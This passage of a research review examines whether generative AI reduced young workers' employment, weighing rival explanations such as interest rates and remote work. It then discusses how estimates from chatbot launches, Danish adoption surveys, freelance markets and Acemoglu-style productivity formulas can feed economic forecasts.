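The size of the gap depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP data but by only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The results are similar for professional, information and financial services, where both sources show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than less exposed ones. Young people who would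 once have joined ADP's clients may have found similar jobs elsewhere, in which case the ADP gap overstates their loss. Part of the difference may also come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey.

Government employment records give firmer support for a decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) compared industries within American states and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed fifth of industries, while employment in less exposed industries remained stable. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Kostøl, 2026) found that among Norwegian private-sector workers as a whole, employment grew by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed between October 2022 and February 2026. The American data for all ages also show only a small difference.

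### Why a hiring slowdown looks like a loss of young workers

The American gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. This matters because a hiring slowdown from any cause affects the youngest group first.

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) gives the example of an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year, the 22-to-25 group shrinks by 25%, because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds are hired. Every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues age into it, so a comparison by age would suggest that something had targeted young workers.

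The same arithmetic affects how to read a gap that keeps widening. Suppose that an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 25, all hired at 22, and that it permanently cuts hiring from 100 people a year to 80:

| Years after the cut | Workers aged 22 to 25 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | |
| 1 | 380 | −5% |
| 2 | 360 | −10% |
| 3 | 340 | −15% |
| 4 | 320 | −20% |
| 5 | 320 | −20% |

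A single, lasting cut in hiring that never deepens would keep reducing the number of young workers for four years. If the cut had come in November 2022, the loss would have been about 13% by July 2025 and 18% by June 2026, close to the 15% and 19% in the ADP data. The widening gap is therefore not evidence that AI's effect on hiring has grown. Real workers change jobs, so their numbers would adjust faster than in this example.

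If the slowdown in this example had been temporary, with hiring back at 100 after one year, the loss would have stayed at 5% until that year's small intake turned 26. For the gap to keep widening into 2026, hiring in exposed jobs must have stayed low relative to other jobs.

Comparing senior and junior vacancies is one way to test for a general slowdown. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that American job postings for senior and junior roles in the most exposed occupations fell at about the same rate, which suggests that employers were not singling out junior roles. But postings don't measure hiring, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap in actual hiring rates between more and less exposed young workers. Higher Ed Dive reports a study by Rodgers and Kassens that allows for both a general slowdown and an effect of AI. They describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy and attribute about a third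 of the rise in unemployment among 18-to-24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills.

### Interest rates, the end of the pandemic boom and tax

The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, think the rate increases explain the decline better than AI does. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release. They also fell further than other postings in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

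The two economists also argue that companies could not have replaced junior staff so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for large companies. This is a strong objection to blaming AI for the early losses, though a company can also stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work.

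When Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) control for firm-level shocks in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, the decline in employment becomes significant only in 2024. They accept that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier losses.

One way to test each rival explanation is to control for how strongly it should affect each occupation. The table shows how far young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed fifth, using ADP firms observed since 2018:

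| Characteristic of the occupation held constant | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and degrees together | −8.0 (not significant) |

Controlling for interest rates barely changes the estimates, because the jobs most sensitive to rates are in fields such as construction, where AI exposure is low. However, the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies. Tucker, using a different method, estimated that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative losses by mid-2025. Interest rates therefore probably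 explain some but not most of the decline.

The reversal of the pandemic boom in technology hiring cannot be the main cause of the estimated gap, because excluding computer occupations leaves the gap essentially unchanged and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. But the pandemic also changed employment in exposed occupations more broadly. Relative to the least exposed occupations, their employment rose by about 13 points to a peak in mid-2020, returned to its earlier level by November 2022, and then fell another 17 points.

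Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple return to normal would have stopped in late 2022. That is reasonable, so something else must explain the later losses. But the decline averaged about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's launch, so a placebo launch date in 2021, like those used for Reddit, would probably have shown a decline too.

Starting in 2022, an amendment to Section 174 of the American tax code stopped companies from deducting research spending, including software development, in the year they spent it. This may have discouraged them from hiring programmers, but it doesn't explain job losses in customer service well. The results that exclude technology firms and computer occupations also count against this explanation. A more direct test would compare employment in the same occupation at companies that do a lot of research and companies that do little.

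**Offshoring and remote work.** Jobs that can be done from home may also be easier to move abroad. But the gap also appears among jobs that can't be done remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist, so offshoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A direct test would check whether the same companies hired for the same roles in other countries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job ads, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis with payroll data, they found an effect for AI exposure and none for remote work.

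Controlling for education halves the gap. In the sample of firms observed since 2021, it reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically significant. One explanation is that something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. Another is that AI may be best at knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect. These explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. A range of roughly 6 to 19 points is a fairer summary than any single estimate, though it does not account for every other possible cause.

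### What exposure scores measure

The main score in the payroll study rates whether a language model could help with each of an occupation's tasks. It does not measure whether anyone uses one, so an accountant whose employer bans chatbots gets the same score as one who uses them all day. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* points out that such scores leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how quickly employers adopt AI.

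Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other exposure scores and found that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10% to 13% with each. But most scores rate well-paid office work highly, so any shock to office work would produce similar results with all of them.

The results change more when the researchers use records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Anthropic labels conversations as automation or augmentation, and each occupation gets a score for both. Occupations one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10% lower employment growth among their youngest workers. Higher augmentation made no significant difference for them, but was associated with about 2% higher growth among workers aged 41 to 49.

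This pattern is harder to attribute to interest rates or remote work, which have no obvious connection to how people use Claude. It is probably the study's best evidence that AI played a part. But the usage records date from 2025 and 2026, after much of the decline, so they may partly reflect how work had already changed. People in the occupations with the lowest augmentation scores also hardly used Claude, which makes it hard to compare different ways of using AI.

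The decline was also steepest in the states that use Claude most relative to their workforce. But those states may differ in other ways, including how much they depend on technology companies, so this comparison has many of the same weaknesses.

### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured adoption directly in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations such as accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared adopters with non-adopters in the same occupation before and after ChatGPT's launch.

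Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After the launch, pay and hours changed no differently for the two groups, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

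Early-career employment fell in several of these Danish occupations too. Workers early in their careers made up about 8% of employment in the 11 occupations, and that share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. If AI were responsible through the firms that adopted it, the fall should have been larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference, and could rule out an extra fall of more than about 0.33 points. About 43% of workplaces encouraged use, so the most their adoption could explain is:

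0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points

This is less than a quarter of the decline, which is why they conclude that adoption is not the main driver.

The limit is somewhat too tight, because workers also used chatbots at workplaces that did nothing to promote them. About 7% did so daily, compared with 18% where the employer encouraged use but provided no training or company chatbot. If the effect on early-career jobs is proportional to daily use, this 11-point difference could have caused at most a 0.33-point fall, or 0.03 points for each point of use. Average daily use across all workplaces would be about 12%, so chatbots could explain up to 0.35 points, more than half of the decline. The best estimate is still zero, but the data do not exclude a substantial effect.

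The comparison would also miss any effect that adopters and non-adopters share. A company might stop hiring juniors because it expects to adopt AI later, or because its customers now use AI instead of its services. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers must be small, since adopters would affect other firms only if their own pay or employment changed. That is a good argument against spillovers from adopting employers, but not against hiring freezes based on expected AI adoption. Their data also end in 2024, before AI agents became common, so they do not contradict American losses that appeared later.

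### Fewer jobs or different tasks

Pay and employment can stay the same while the work changes. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other job tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces with AI initiatives had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere.

An occupation's exposure score normally stays fixed, so it cannot capture such changes. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) instead uses language models to score the tasks in each of 9.4 million American job ads from January 2021 to June 2025. Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs (reallocation) or remove exposed tasks from the jobs they advertise (redesign).

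An invented example shows how to separate the two. Half of all ads are for writing jobs, where AI could help with 60% of the tasks, and half are for sales jobs, where it could help with 20%. Average exposure is 40%. Later, writing jobs make up only 40% of ads, and employers have rewritten sales jobs so that their exposure is 10%. The average is now 30%, and the fall of 10 points has three parts:

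reallocation: −0.10 × 60 + 0.10 × 20 = −4 points

redesign: 0.50 × (−10) = −5 points

interaction: 0.10 × (−10) = −1 point

The interaction arises because the jobs that became less exposed also became more common. In the real data from the third quarter of 2023 onward, reallocation accounted for 52% of the fall in exposure, redesign for 39.5% and the interaction for 8.5%. Reallocation accounted for 71% of the change in senior jobs, while junior jobs changed through a wider mix of the three.

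A study that gives each occupation a fixed score would miss the redesign. These percentages do not measure how many jobs disappeared, because employers might be advertising fewer writing jobs, or the same number and more of other jobs. They may also rewrite an ad without changing what the employee does.

The decomposition also does not show that AI caused either change. Exposure in job ads rose until early 2022, fell during 2023 and then partly recovered, so it peaked around when interest rates began to rise. Slower hiring in finance and software would also appear as reallocation away from exposed jobs. Redesign is harder to explain by interest rates, but a researcher would still need to show that employers who adopted AI changed their ads more than similar employers who did not.

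### Why freelancers lost work sooner

Freelance writing jobs fell sharply soon after ChatGPT's launch, while total employment in exposed occupations barely changed. Both can be right because a freelance posting and a salaried job are different units of work.

A client often hires a freelancer for one task, so the whole job disappears if AI can do that task, whereas an employee's job combines many tasks. Suppose a company pays a freelancer to write product descriptions and employs a marketing assistant who spends one day a week writing them. If AI takes over the descriptions, the freelancer loses that work, but the assistant keeps the job and has that day for other tasks. The employer may even give the assistant whatever remains of the freelancer's work.

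Contract length matters too. A freelance contract soon ends anyway, but dismissing an employee may involve severance pay, legal risk and the loss of someone who knows the business. A company that wants 10% fewer writers can instead stop hiring and wait for people to leave. If 15% leave each year, it reaches its target after eight months. Total employment falls slowly during that time, but entry-level hiring falls at once because there are no openings for new graduates.

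Hiring and firing cost little in Denmark, much as in the United States, so dismissal costs alone cannot explain the Danish results. The variety of tasks within a job probably matters more there. That variety is also a reason not to apply percentage losses from freelance marketplaces to salaried employment, even in the same occupation.

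## What these estimates can support in an economic forecast

An estimate of what a chatbot did to a forum or a freelance market describes the past. To forecast from it, someone has to add assumptions about at least five other things:

| What a forecast needs | What the studies identify |
|---|---|
| Future capability | Nothing directly, since each estimate covers the models available at the time |
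| Adoption | Past use, and sometimes what happened when a company gave more people access |
| The response of demand to lower prices | Very little, because most studies use launch dates rather than price changes |
| New tasks for people | Some description, such as the Danish workers who now check AI output |
| Adjustment across the economy | Almost nothing, because a comparison between groups leaves out any effect they share |

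*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, task reassignment and employment change as separate stages. A forecast that skips adoption and reassignment can greatly overstate the change in employment. If AI could do 40% of an occupation's tasks, half of employers adopt it, and those employers give it half of those tasks, AI takes over 10% of the occupation's tasks, which does not mean that 10% of the jobs are lost.

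### Estimates tied to one product

The version of ChatGPT that people used instead of Stack Overflow in early 2023 is no longer available. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly such products lose market share, using data on 358 model versions from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. The most capable versions typically lost half their share of revenue within 12 weeks and 96% within a year. The companies stopped offering versions after a median of 16 months.

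That 96% is a relative loss. Revenue on the marketplace grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year, so the median top version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before.

The speed of replacement also depends on what people use the models for. In programming, a top version lost half its share of use in nine weeks. In role-play it took seven months, and in translation the share did not decline. An old estimate may therefore stay relevant longer for translators than for programmers. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily. Large companies probably move more slowly, while ordinary chatbot users often get a new model as soon as it comes out.

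Even launches in the same year can have different effects. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mainly took use from older versions, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without any immediate fall in the use of other models. An average over past launches would hide this difference and be a poor guide to the next launch.

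The mix of adopters also changes. The early chatbot adopters in Padilla and colleagues' study had been making 33 web searches a week, so a 22% fall meant about 7 fewer searches. If a later adopter starts from the panel's average of 8, the same percentage fall means fewer than 2. Multiplying the early loss by the number of new users would then exaggerate the total, even if everyone's searches fell by the same percentage.

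A forecast can also badly underestimate a decline. Someone in mid-2023 might have combined Stack Overflow's 25% loss with its earlier decline of 15% a year and predicted about 615,000 questions for 2025, but the site got 108,981.

### Fast capability, slower use

AI capability has been growing much faster than its use at work. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). But people used AI for only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. Todd had forecast 12% by 2027 and thinks that is still on track. If so, use at work will take a year or more to double, while the test score more than doubled in about nine months.

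The two measures are not directly comparable, and a score on mathematics problems is only a rough guide to how useful a model is in an office. But there is also a gap within AI use. Demirer and colleagues rated models on an index of intelligence and found that, in December 2025, about 90% of use on OpenRouter went to models scoring 0.6 or less, although the best available scored above 0.7. People evidently prefer a cheaper model for many purposes.

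A forecast based only on AI capability will tend to predict economic effects too early. One based only on current use will tend to predict them too late, because businesses could adopt existing models much more widely even if no better ones appeared.

### Carrying a 10% relative fall forward

Suppose a study finds that orders for human-written product descriptions fell by 10% relative to a comparison group after a chatbot launched. Prices have not changed yet. A forecaster wants to know how total orders next year will compare with what they would have been without AI, and doesn't know three things:

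- Some of the fall may be only relative. If AI raised orders in the comparison group by 5%, writers themselves lost only about 5%.
- Adoption may grow. If the loss is proportional to the number of chatbot users, it doubles when their number doubles.
- Writers also use AI and may cut their prices. How many more descriptions customers then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, e.

For a price cut of 10%, total orders relative to a world without AI are:

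orders = (1 − writers' own loss × growth in adoption) × 0.9^(−e)

| Share of the 10% that is only relative | Adoption | No price cut | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | −10% | −5% | 0% | +5% |
| None | Doubled | −20% | −16% | −11% | −6% |
| Half | Unchanged | −5% | 0% | +6% | +11% |
| Half | Doubled | −10% | −5% | 0% | +5% |

Before prices respond, all four forecasts are negative. A 10% price cut, which could easily happen within a year, would leave them ranging from −16% to +11%. If adoption doesn't change and the elasticity is 1.5, a 7% price cut is enough to cancel the 10% loss.

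The table doesn't cover every possibility. If AI also took orders from the comparison group, writers lost more than 10% of their orders. Hours of work can also fall even when orders rise. If writers can charge 10% less because each description takes 10% less time, an elasticity of 1.5 gives the 5% gain in orders shown in the first row, but a 5% loss of hours. Hours would grow only with an elasticity above 2.

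### How demand responds to cheaper AI

Reliable elasticity estimates are scarce for services that AI makes cheaper. There is more evidence on demand for AI itself, which companies mostly sell by the token, a short piece of text. Rogelberg (2026) reports that spending on AI is rising even as tokens get cheaper. That would happen if the elasticity were above 1, but also if better models attracted new customers even if prices had not fallen.

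Demirer and colleagues tried to separate price from quality by comparing companies that sell access to the same model. They estimate a price elasticity just above 1. Part of that response is customers switching between sellers, so total use probably rises by less than 1% when every seller cuts prices by 1%. They say they could not fully rule out other influences on prices. *State of AI* (2026) likewise describes overall demand as inelastic, but reports that some very cheap models have spread to far more tasks.

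All these results concern the short run. A business may barely respond to a cheaper model this month but build a new product around it next year.

A discount in the summer of 2026 produced a much larger response. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of OpenAI's Terra model rose 5.6-fold while it was discounted, and use of the smaller Luna model rose 13.8-fold. Use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose only 1.1-fold. In later posts, OpenRouter said that most of the increase was a mix of new use (market expansion) and use taken from competitors (diversion). These figures are hard to turn into an elasticity for the whole market because the models were new and their use might have grown quickly without the discount.

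### Acemoglu's calculation

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on the whole American economy from studies of individual tasks. The published version, Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a small cost saving in one activity raises total productivity by the saving times the activity's share of the economy. The calculation has four steps:

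1. AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic value.
2. Businesses would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of these tasks. This is the average from one study of writing and one of customer support.
4. Labour is about 57% of the total cost.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.007

The estimated productivity gain is about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowered this to roughly 0.5% because the early studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives a higher estimate for GDP, 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, because firms also invest more when production gets cheaper.

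This formula does not include diversion. It requires the amount clients saved on the jobs they no longer posted, which a 20% fall in freelance postings doesn't measure.

The calculation's main advantage is that anyone can see which step they disagree with. The 23% is probably the weakest step, because it comes from research on computer vision, a different technology with different costs. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, which must have made many more tasks profitable.

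The 27% also leaves out any improvement in AI after 2023, and the calculation gives no value to new products, faster science or new kinds of work. Acemoglu defends this in the MIT article by saying that nobody knows yet what the new tasks for people will be. That is a fair reason not to put a number on them, but it doesn't imply that they will be worth nothing.

### Putting better models into the formula

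*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested how much workers benefit from better models. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, either without AI or with one of 13 models chosen at random. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. The quality of the models' own work rose with the computing power used to train them, but the quality of the work people did with their help did not. Perhaps people stopped when the result seemed good enough.

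Merali then put continued progress into Acemoglu's formula and got a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199

This calculation drops the 23%, so it in effect assumes that businesses will use AI for every task it could affect. It also replaces the 27% saving with a gain of 175.1%. That gain must be a rise in output per hour, because a saving cannot exceed 100% of the cost. Such a rise would cut the labour cost of each unit by 64% (1 − 1 ÷ 2.751).

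What a 64% saving is worth depends on how much more people buy at the lower price. If affected labour makes up a share s of the economy, its cost per unit falls by x and demand has a constant elasticity e, the area under the demand curve gives:

gain = s × [(1 − x)^(1 − e) − 1] ÷ (e − 1)

At an elasticity of exactly 1, this becomes −s × ln(1 − x). The results are as follows:

| Affected labour, share of economy | Saving | Quantity fixed (e = 0) | e = 1 | e = 2 |
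|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (with the 23%) | 27% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 2.6% (with the 23%) | 64% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| 11.3% (without the 23%) | 64% | 7.2% | 11.5% | 19.9% |

Acemoglu's 0.7% is in the top left cell and Merali's 20% is in the bottom right. Multiplying by 175.1% is therefore equivalent to assuming a high elasticity of 2. With a more cautious elasticity of 1, the gain would be about 11%, and restoring the 23% factor would lower it to under 3%.

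New demand adds little to the gain in the top row, where the saving is modest, but nearly triples it when the saving is 64%. Leaving out new demand was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but it becomes a serious omission if AI makes some work very cheap. The bottom row is a rough estimate because the formula assumes that the affected labour is a small part of the economy.

Other models fall between these results or well above them. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, or about 5% to 14% over ten years, with different assumptions about adoption and which tasks are profitable to automate. OECD economists estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points a year from a model in which sectors that AI barely affects can limit the overall gain. If people don't buy much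 more of what AI makes cheap, they spend a growing share of income on everything else, where productivity grows slowly.

Models at the other extreme assume that AI also automates research. New ideas then raise output, which pays for more AI, and growth can accelerate without a fixed limit. None of the studies of forums, clicks or freelancers can test that mechanism.

### Forecasts that separate capability from its effects

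Karger and colleagues asked people directly for their forecasts of GDP and work rather than choosing a single model, so respondents could include new demand, new tasks or anything else they thought relevant. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public.

Each forecaster gave an overall forecast and separate ones for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The median forecast in every group was for annual GDP growth of 2.5%, slightly above the 2% in typical official forecasts. In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most tasks, economists expected growth of 3.5% by 2050, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55%, and attributed about half of the fall to AI.

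The separate scenarios also show that the experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. Better tests of AI models would therefore settle only a small part of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, lists the economists' reasons for expecting slow effects, including a shortage of energy and chips, work in which people remain the bottleneck, and the decades it took for electricity and computers to raise productivity.

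### How earlier forecasts fared

Todd compared about 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that most people had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on political questions, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders overestimated it a little.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models had reached about three times that by September.

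Forecasts of economic variables did better:

| Variable | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | None large (most forecasters) | None large |

The last row is only modest evidence of forecasting skill. Large economic effects within two years would have been unusual for any technology, so a forecaster could have predicted their absence without knowing anything about AI. Todd also chose which forecasts to review. The record comes from a period when few businesses had changed much, and it would be risky to assume that economists will be equally accurate once more businesses do.

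Still, going by the record, a forecaster who raised their estimate of job losses in proportion to how far capability had beaten expectations would have made the forecast less accurate.

### Which uses the estimates support

| Use | Support | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an early loss in a named market | Good | Frequent counts, a comparison group that AI barely affects, placebo dates |
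| Comparing groups | Fairly good | The same data and period for both, and checks for other shocks that hit one group harder |
| Setting a bound | Moderate | A narrow range, and a known direction for the remaining biases |
| Predicting next year in the same market | Weak | Current adoption, recent prices, and a record of correct predictions by the same method |
| Predicting total employment or output | Very weak | Demand elasticities, evidence on new tasks, and a model of the whole economy |

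Early losses are the easiest to use in a forecast because they require few extra assumptions. If writing jobs have already fallen by a fifth relative to other freelance work, a writer or a platform can act on that without knowing what will happen to the economy. Comparisons between groups, as in the studies of young workers, are harder to use because other shocks can affect one group more than another.

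Bounds can be more useful for planning than a best guess. At the click rates in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, websites would lose about 38% of their Google clicks if a summary appeared on every search. A publisher could use that as a rough worst case, but only while the summaries stay as they were in early 2026 and people don't leave Google altogether.

A forecaster should test a method on past years before using it to predict the next one. For instance, a model fitted to data up to mid-2024 should at least predict the second half of 2024 better than a straight line through the earlier trend. Few of the studies report such a test, since their purpose was to explain what had happened.

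Predicting total employment requires so many additional assumptions that they mostly determine the answer. In the table based on Acemoglu's formula, changing three assumptions raised the productivity gain from 0.7% to 20%. Even a correct productivity figure would not show how many people will have jobs.

### Data that would improve forecasts

An AI company could give a new product to some cities or countries a few months before others, in random order. OpenAI released ChatGPT Search in stages, but by type of account, so the groups differed from the start. Randomising whole places would also capture effects on people who don't use the product, such as local freelancers who lose clients. However, the company would have to delay the launch for some customers, probably for longer than it would like.

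**Randomised prices.** Hardly any of the studies observed a price change, although that is the most direct test of substitution. In July 2026 OpenAI cut Luna's price by about 80% and Terra's by 20%, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). If it had first offered the lower prices to a random half of its business customers, researchers could have compared how much the two halves spent on freelancers:

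cross-price elasticity = % change in spending on freelancers ÷ % change in the price of AI

Suppose a 20% cut in the price of AI assistants lowered spending on freelancers by 2%. If freelance rates were unchanged, the cross-price elasticity would be 0.1, and the positive sign would mean that AI and freelancers are substitutes. An estimate based on a discount lasting a few weeks would understate the long-run response, because few firms reorganise their work for a temporary price.

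Stevens had records of payments but not of payrolls or output, and the Danish researchers had to ask workers about their use of AI. Linking a business's AI use to its payroll, purchases and sales would show whether work disappeared, moved to employees or grew. According to the policy group ARI, economists have asked the US Department of Labor for more timely and detailed data on AI and jobs. Linked records would need strict privacy protection because data on AI use can reveal a lot about a company and its staff.

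Researchers who publish a prediction before a model comes out can't adjust it to fit the result. Such predictions now take little effort to produce, since *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI systems match or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. We don't yet know whether they are as good at conditional questions, such as how a release would change the number of writing jobs. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because we can't observe what happens both with and without the release. Staged access would largely solve this problem, because forecasters could predict the difference in outcomes between cities that get a product first and those that get it later, then check their predictions within months.
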